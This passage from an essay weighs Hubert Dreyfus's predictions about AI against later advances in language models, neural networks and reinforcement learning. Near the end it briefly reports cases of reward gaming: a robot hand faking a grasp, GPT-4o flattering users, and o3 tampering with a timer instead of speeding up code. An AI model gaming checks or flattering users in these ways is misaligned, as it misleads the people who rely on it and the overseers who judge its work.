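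Critics doubted that the programs had acquired common sense. Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found in 2018 that word association could give away the answer to 37 of the 273 items. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired, a program can pick "roof" because that word occurs with "repaired" more often than "tree" does. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Levesque's two co-authors helped to write, accepted that programs had beaten the test but warned against treating this as proof of common sense. The warning was reasonable for models that had trained on one type of puzzle, but it is less convincing for the models of 2026, which follow long instructions in ordinary English, full of pronouns that nobody chose for a test.

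Translation followed the same pattern, but more slowly. The clearest success before 1992 was Canada's Météo system, which translated weather bulletins from English into French. This fit Dreyfus's theory, because bulletins use a small vocabulary in a fixed situation. Language models now translate ordinary prose between major languages about as well as a competent adult, though they do worse in languages with little written text to learn from. Tom Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their 2024 report on an annual comparison of translation systems "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" (LLM means large language model, and MT means machine translation).

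By 1992 there was already a small exception to Dreyfus's forecast about pattern recognition. In 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs described a neural network that read handwritten digits from American mail with a 1 percent error rate, after rejecting the least clear 9 percent. The exception was small because there are only ten digits. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested something nearer to the 1972 wording in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They distorted photographs, for instance by adding noise or reducing the contrast, and compared networks with people who saw each picture only briefly. The best networks did better than the people on most tests, although they made different mistakes.

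Dreyfus had claimed that digital computers could not do the task even in principle. A long run of failures up to 1992 could make that claim more plausible but could not prove it. A digital machine that does the task refutes the claim, even if it makes some mistakes a human would not.

### One skill without the others

The forecast of "no piecemeal breakthrough" was already wrong for games in 1992. Deep Thought played chess better than almost any adult and could do nothing else. Dreyfus replied on NewsHour that such a performance counts for little in a "completely circumscribed, formal domain". But in 1972 he had listed game playing first among the skills he said depended on the whole human way of being in the world.

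Translation also counts against him, though less clearly. The neural networks that Google introduced in 2016 and DeepL in 2017 learned from sentences paired with their translations, did nothing but translate, and often produced fluent text. Today's best machine translators, however, learned from text on almost every subject and can also answer questions, summarise a contract or write code. This partly supports his view that using a language is not a self-contained skill, but not his further claim that a machine would first need to share the human way of life.

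### Madeleine and the need for a body

The television programme that set Dreyfus against Lenat used the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, to counter Dreyfus's argument about the body. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not read braille with her hands, but she had learned a great deal about the world from books people read to her. Lenat argued that a computer could likewise do without a human-like body.

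Dreyfus answered that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She was an expert at talking to people, she had physical and emotional feelings, and her body had an inside and an outside and could move around in the world, if only with help. All this let her imagine the situations in the books. He wrote that Lenat had overlooked the possibility that people need a body's skills and an imagination before they can learn common sense, whether from life or from reading. This is a good answer to Lenat, but it defends only a possibility, whereas in 1972 Dreyfus had said that a language-using machine "would have to have a body". Sacks also reports that Madeleine learned to use her hands at about sixty and became a sculptor, so her education from books came before any skill in handling things.

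The sociologist Harry Collins sided with Lenat. In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of the 1992 edition, Collins (1996) accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but said that Dreyfus wrongly attributed the features of a group to every member of it. For example, Dreyfus thought that a talking lion would not share the human concept of a chair, because its legs bend the wrong way for sitting. Collins replied that people have the concept because most of them sit, and that an individual who can't sit can still learn it from the others. On this view, a machine needs a way to join a society more than it needs a body, and Collins urged researchers to ask whether they could mechanise the ability to be socialised. He also complained that Dreyfus overlooked how much users do to make up for a computer's shortcomings.

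Collins had some evidence from his own career. He spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves and, without ever doing their practical work, learned to talk about it well enough to pass as one of them in a blind question-and-answer test. Dreyfus held that nobody could understand a practice without mastering it. Collins pointed out in *Interactional Imogen* (2020) that this committed Dreyfus to saying that a good sports coach must have played at the highest level. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016), Collins had concluded that language is at least as important as bodily practice in forming people's understanding of the world, and often more so.

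By 2020, though, Collins thought he had agreed with Lenat too quickly. Unlike a computer, Madeleine had inherited a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies and speech. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes without learning to talk. Collins still believed that a machine with a sufficiently brain-like design could learn a culture through conversation alone. He left open whether anyone could build such a machine without giving it a body, or at least a sense of up and down, movement and gravity.

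Language models have largely settled the question for fluency. They learn mainly from text and have no limbs, childhood or evolutionary history. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat by text with a person and a program for five minutes and then say which was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is short, but a program that people pick as the human more often than the real person is certainly using a natural language. The result best fits Collins's 1996 position. People with bodies wrote the text, and a machine without a body could learn much of what they knew from it.

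Others argue that such models still lack a world. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and machine ratings of about 4,400 words. The models agreed well with people about qualities such as emotional tone, less well about how things look, feel or smell, and worst about actions of the hands, feet and other parts of the body. Models also trained on images did better on visual qualities. So text does leave something out, although cameras and other sensors may supply part of it. Guo (2026), in a paper on the dispute between Dreyfus and Collins, credits the study of embodied cognition with restoring the body to a central place in the theory of mind. That may be right about people, but the 1972 forecast was about what a machine would need to use language and recognise complex patterns, and machines now do both without a body.

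### Did Dreyfus mean only rule-based programs?

Dreyfus's defenders can say that he never ruled out machine intelligence as such. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, correctly argues that Collins misread Dreyfus as criticising every possible form of AI. On NewsHour, Dreyfus said he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons should not be intelligent, and he limited his objection to symbol manipulation.

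The 1972 book instead placed the limit at digital machines. Dreyfus wrote that human needs "cannot be simulated on a digital machine", because such a machine only passes through a series of definite states, and that robots for nonformal tasks would have to be "entirely different from present digital computers". Language models run on digital computers that are vastly faster but still work in definite states. The models also do not simulate the brain's physics, the indirect route that Dreyfus allowed in a note. In his letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he summed up his position as "my claim that computers can't be clever", with no exception for computers that learn.

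Dreyfus's own division of the field rules out another defence, that he meant only that machines could not do these things in the human way. He asked separately whether people think by following formal rules and whether a digital machine could handle a formal description of human behaviour "no matter how generated", and he answered no to both.

In the passage that helps his case most, Dreyfus left open whether a computer could learn as a child does. He also wrote in his table that people pick up nonformal skills from "perspicuous examples", and learning from examples is roughly how language models acquired theirs. This makes his error about language and patterns less serious, but it doesn't help his account of chess, because Deep Blue was a rule-based program.

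## The partial turn to neural networks and its own forecasts

Learning from examples also drew Dreyfus to neural networks in 1992. Newell and Simon had admitted that the main support for symbolic AI was "negative evidence", the lack of any specific rival. Dreyfus, who wrote much of this part of the introduction with his brother Stuart, now offered neural networks as a rival. A trained network can respond to new situations without anyone supplying a theory of the subject, meaning fixed features and principles from which the right responses follow. Dreyfus compared himself and Stuart to Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, who comes out of a manhole holding a red flag just as the revolutionaries arrive.

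The Dreyfus brothers had taken most of this step in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, published in the journal *Daedalus* in winter 1988. They argued that researchers had dropped neural networks around 1970 without refuting them. Minsky and Papert had proved in 1969 that networks with one layer of adjustable connections could not do some simple tasks, such as telling an odd number of dots from an even one, without impractically many components. Their proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but most of the field gave up on those too.

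The Dreyfus brothers welcomed neural networks cautiously, and Hubert later became more doubtful. In 1988 they wrote that network modelling "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". By 1992, when the field was booming, he thought failure "looks likely".

### From digital computers to symbol systems

In 1972 Dreyfus had placed the limit of artificial intelligence at the digital computer, but the neural networks he welcomed in 1992 were largely programs running on digital computers. He now wrote that computers running such simulations "do not count as physical symbol systems", which moved the limit from a type of machine to a way of programming it.

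A footnote in the 1988 essay contains the best defence of this move. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished the zeros and ones inside any computer, which need not stand for anything, from the symbols of symbolic AI, which stand for things such as a bishop or a fever. In a simulated network, the zeros and ones encode connection strengths, and no single strength has to stand for anything. The distinction is sound, but Dreyfus had not relied on it in 1972. A computer simulating a network still passes through definite states, so his old argument against digital machines, if it worked, would also have ruled out simulated networks. He had changed his mind, although he presented the stages of his critique as forming one coherent position.

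The philosopher Michael Sharkey thinks Dreyfus's turn to neural networks went too far. In *Dreyfus on AI*, Sharkey (2023) accuses him of "excessive receptivity" to a kind of AI that reduces intelligence to electrical events. This complaint is about what intelligence is, though, and Dreyfus expected networks to achieve rather little.

### Do networks discover a theory?

NETtalk, a neural network from the 1980s, learned to read English aloud. It took in seven characters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. Its connection strengths were random at first, so it produced noise, but after many hours of training people could easily understand its speech. Researchers examined the hidden units, which lie between input and output, in versions that had started from different random strengths, and found no consistent features. If the networks had learned the theory of English spelling,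 they should all have learned the same one, so Dreyfus took the result as support for his view that skill needs no theory.

Dreyfus weakens this conclusion in one of his own notes, where he reports that the relations among patterns of activity had a consistent structure whatever the starting strengths of the connections. He set this structure aside because it depended on the correct pronunciation as well as on the letters. But a theory of English pronunciation has to connect letters with sounds, so a structure that depends on both is roughly what one would expect.

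In the same note Dreyfus withdrew an argument he and Stuart had made in 1988. They had claimed that since teaching a network one more example can change what its units respond to, the units cannot have captured fixed features of the subject. He now saw that this begged the question, because a network that had found the right features would have got the new example right and needed no correction.

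Later researchers repeated the comparison on larger networks. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues trained image networks from different random starts and found that some features appeared reliably while others did not. The results were clearer in chess, which Dreyfus had used as his example of what finding a theory would mean. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could read human concepts such as king safety from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had never seen a human game. This doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses those concepts. But in a later study, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on related puzzles.

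Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that networks trained on different data, even pictures and text, are converging on one way of representing the world. But agreement between vision and language models reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1 on their measure. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that the size of a network inflates some similarity scores, and that the similarity left after correcting for this is mostly in which items are close neighbours.

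Dreyfus was right that a network can acquire a skill without anyone writing down a theory. But he was too quick to infer from one small network that networks don't learn shared structure on their own.

### Tanks and sunshine

Dreyfus used a story about the US Army to show how networks go wrong. Researchers trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks in it from photographs without them. The network succeeded, even on pictures held back from training, but failed on a new set. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

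Dreyfus gave no source for this, and it may never have happened. Gwern Branwen, who traced the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found many versions that disagree on the details and no report of the original failure. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. Afterwards, Fredkin suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. If this is the origin, the story began as a question from the audience, and later tellers added the failed test.

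Researchers have since documented this problem many times, though Dreyfus's own example is doubtful. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that the networks did worse on images from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. Networks could also identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, which helps with the diagnosis if one hospital has more pneumonia patients. Chantal Shaib and colleagues (2025) showed that language models take shortcuts too, sometimes answering from the grammatical pattern of a question. For example, a model may answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because the words follow the pattern of a question about where Paris is.

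### What counts as the same?

The tank story illustrated Dreyfus's broader argument about how networks generalise. A network has to give new inputs of the same type the same output, but any set of examples fits many definitions of "same type". People see a shape and its mirror image as similar. A machine that grouped things by their shadows, or by whether they had any red on them, would not be making a logical mistake, but people would call it stupid. Dreyfus cited recent statistical work to argue that designers must use the network's architecture to rule out unwanted generalisations in advance. The network then has only the intelligence its designer built in for one context, and cannot adapt to another. He suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do.

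The first premise is correct, since examples alone never determine how to generalise to new cases, but the next step is flawed. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can memorise pictures with completely random labels, so the architecture does not rule out absurd generalisations. Yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. The training procedure evidently favours some solutions over others without anyone listing the acceptable ones.

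More data can also replace built-in assumptions. Image networks of the 2010s were designed to treat a pattern as the same wherever it appeared in the picture. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested a design with much less of this built in. It did somewhat worse than the older kind after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. Language models also adapt to context far more than Dreyfus expected, and can follow a rule that the user has just invented.

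Neural networks still do not always judge similarity as people do. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered pictures so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network mistook a dog, for example, for a cat. They labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a new network on pictures like this, nearly all of which looked mislabelled to a person. The new network still recognised many cats in unaltered pictures, because it had learned from patterns that do go with cats but that people can't see. As Dreyfus had put it, one could say that such a network has been using a different definition of "type" all along.

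Dreyfus described a real problem, but his forecast of failure was wrong. Neural networks did have to acquire human judgements of similarity, but they learned them mostly from enormous quantities of human text and pictures and did not need a brain-like architecture.

### Learning by trial and error

Dreyfus also objected that when a network learns from labelled examples, the trainer who chooses the labels supplies the intelligence. When oil exporters set off the energy crisis of 1973, even the trainer might not have known the new right answers. Dreyfus therefore preferred reinforcement learning, in which a device learns by trial and error from a signal that measures how good or bad each action was.

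His example was a device that learns the shortest route from A to B in a city. Suppose that from A it can take a 300-metre street to corner C or a 200-metre street to corner D, and that C is 400 metres from B while D is 700. The device has no map. For each corner it keeps an estimate, V, of the shortest distance left to B. After each street it corrects the estimate for the corner it has just left:

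new V(here) = V(here) + α × [street length + V(next) − V(here)]

The bracket measures how much longer the trip now looks than the device's earlier estimate, and α sets how far to adjust that estimate. In this example, α is ½ and the estimates are 800 for A, 500 for C and 700 for D. The device goes from A to C. Since 300 + 500 equals the estimate of 800, nothing changes. It then reaches B from C in 400 metres instead of 500, so C's estimate falls to 450. On the next trip, going from A to C gives 300 + 450 = 750, which is shorter than 800, so A's estimate falls to 775 and the device becomes more likely to choose C. If it tries D, the total is 200 + 700 = 900, which is longer than the estimate, so it becomes less likely to choose D again. After many trips the device nearly always goes through C, and A's estimate settles near the true 700, though the device has never compared two whole routes.

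Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied the same idea to backgammon, which has too many positions for a table of estimates. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, used a network to estimate the expected result from each position. The program played against itself, and after every move the learning rule changed the connection strengths, w, to bring the last estimate, Yₜ, closer to the next one:

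change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here ∇Yₖ is how much each connection strength affects an earlier estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Starting with no knowledge beyond the rules, the network reached what Tesauro called a "fairly strong intermediate level" and beat comparable networks trained on expert games. Dreyfus rated it higher, at the level of a good human tournament player.

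Dreyfus thought that matching human experts in this way would require at least two improvements, "neither of which appears achievable based on current knowledge". One was a way for a device to assign fairly accurate values to new situations when trained on only a fraction of them. The other was a sense of relevance, including the ability to actively seek relevant information. He concluded that substantial progress towards this kind of brain-inspired AI was "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

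### From backgammon to language models

Tesauro's program had already made some progress on the first improvement. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) put the number of backgammon positions at over 10²⁰. The best network that started from scratch played 200,000 games. At 60 moves each, that is about 12 million positions, or roughly one in ten trillion, so almost every position in a new game was unfamiliar.

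Dreyfus knew this and suggested in a note that backgammon might not require accurate generalisation. An example from Tesauro supports him. Two moves have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the worse move, while one that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 is much less accurate but picks the better one. Backgammon also suits learning by self-play, partly because the dice keep producing varied positions, and a much cruder learning method later did surprisingly well at it. But if a program can play expertly with inaccurate values, expert play requires less than Dreyfus supposed.

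With expert features added to its input, the program soon reached that level. According to Tesauro, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players in 1991, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. *Backgammon Books* quotes Robertie as calling the program "an astonishing achievement for the neural network approach" and saying it had no human knowledge built in. That was true of the earlier experiments, but the version he played used the expert features.

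For the next two decades there were few comparable successes, and Dreyfus's forecast looked reasonable outside backgammon. DeepMind then combined self-play with much larger networks. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and, after three days of training, beat that version 100 games to none. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi and go. It won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

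These programs look ahead, and Dreyfus could object that he had asked about a simpler kind of reinforcement learning, which reacts to a situation directly, as he thought human experts do. But AlphaGo Zero's network was strong even when it chose moves without look-ahead, with a rating only slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The network comes close to the device he described, although it had learned from games played with look-ahead.

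Dreyfus had better reasons for doubting the second improvement. In his example, a baseball manager sends in a substitute batter who has a worse average than the man he replaces but does better in day games and worse against left-handed pitchers. Which of these facts matters depends on the situation, so the regress of contexts from 1972 arises again. Dreyfus considered a program that kept statistics on each feature, but objected that features may matter only in combination, and that the program would soon have too many combinations to track.

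Current language models use a mechanism called attention instead of such a table. It computes from the text at hand how much weight to give each word when processing the others, in a way learned during training. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, follows Heidegger in holding that such a system calculates relevance without caring about anything, but grants that "history proved him partially wrong on the engineering". Agents built on language models also search files and the web for information they lack, which is much of what Dreyfus meant by actively looking for it.

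Dreyfus had also thought that computers would not have enough memory, since the brain has "hundreds of thousands of billions" of adjustable connections. Kimi K2, a capable language model from 2025, has about one trillion, at most one percent as many.

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had rewarded essentially for correct final answers and for putting them in the required format. Its score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. The model had first learned from a vast amount of human text, so its ability did not come from trial and error alone.

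The forecast was therefore wrong by 2016 for games, and within another decade for language. Dreyfus could defend its wording on narrow grounds, because he was writing about machines that copy the brain's own way of finding what is relevant, and today's networks copy the brain only loosely. But he had expected machines to gain these abilities only after researchers discovered how the brain does this, and machines gained them before that discovery.

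### Rewards that nobody can write down

Dreyfus thought that even with all this solved, defining the reward would remain a problem. The task itself determines the reward in finding a route or playing a game, but in ordinary life a programmer would need a rule for how satisfying each action is in each situation. People neither have nor need such a rule, because they sense directly, through their needs, desires and emotions, how they are doing.

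In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to do without the rule. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted their choices:

probability of preferring A to B = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ ÷ (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The robot then learned by trial and error to earn high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone defining the move. OpenAI used the same method on language models, and in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size.

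The method partly confirms Dreyfus's point, since the sense of what is appropriate still comes from people with needs and emotions. But the machine only has to predict what people will approve of, whereas Dreyfus thought it must have needs and emotions of its own.

Approval, however, is an imperfect guide. In one of Christiano's experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users, and attributed the behaviour partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rewards that a program checks automatically have the same weakness. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program faster, it tampered with the timer instead. A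 reward model also learns from past choices, so it is still open to the doubt Dreyfus raised in 1972, when he argued that people discover what they want partly by getting it.

### The same doubts in 2007

Dreyfus (2007) returned to the subject in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, a paper on attempts to build AI on Heidegger's ideas. He found the most promising model in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied how rabbits learn smells. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, and success strengthens the neural connections that were active at the time. The animal's needs thus shape what it notices next, without any stored list of facts about the world.

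Dreyfus argued that modeling the brain would not be enough. Programmers would also have to model "our particular way of being embedded and embodied", including a body with human needs, pleasures and pains, because otherwise things would not matter to the machine as they do to people. Sharkey reads him as seeing no obstacle in principle, only a great deal of work. Dreyfus still dismissed the idea of computers with detailed models of human brains and bodies as fantasy. Nobody has built such a model, and language models do not use one.
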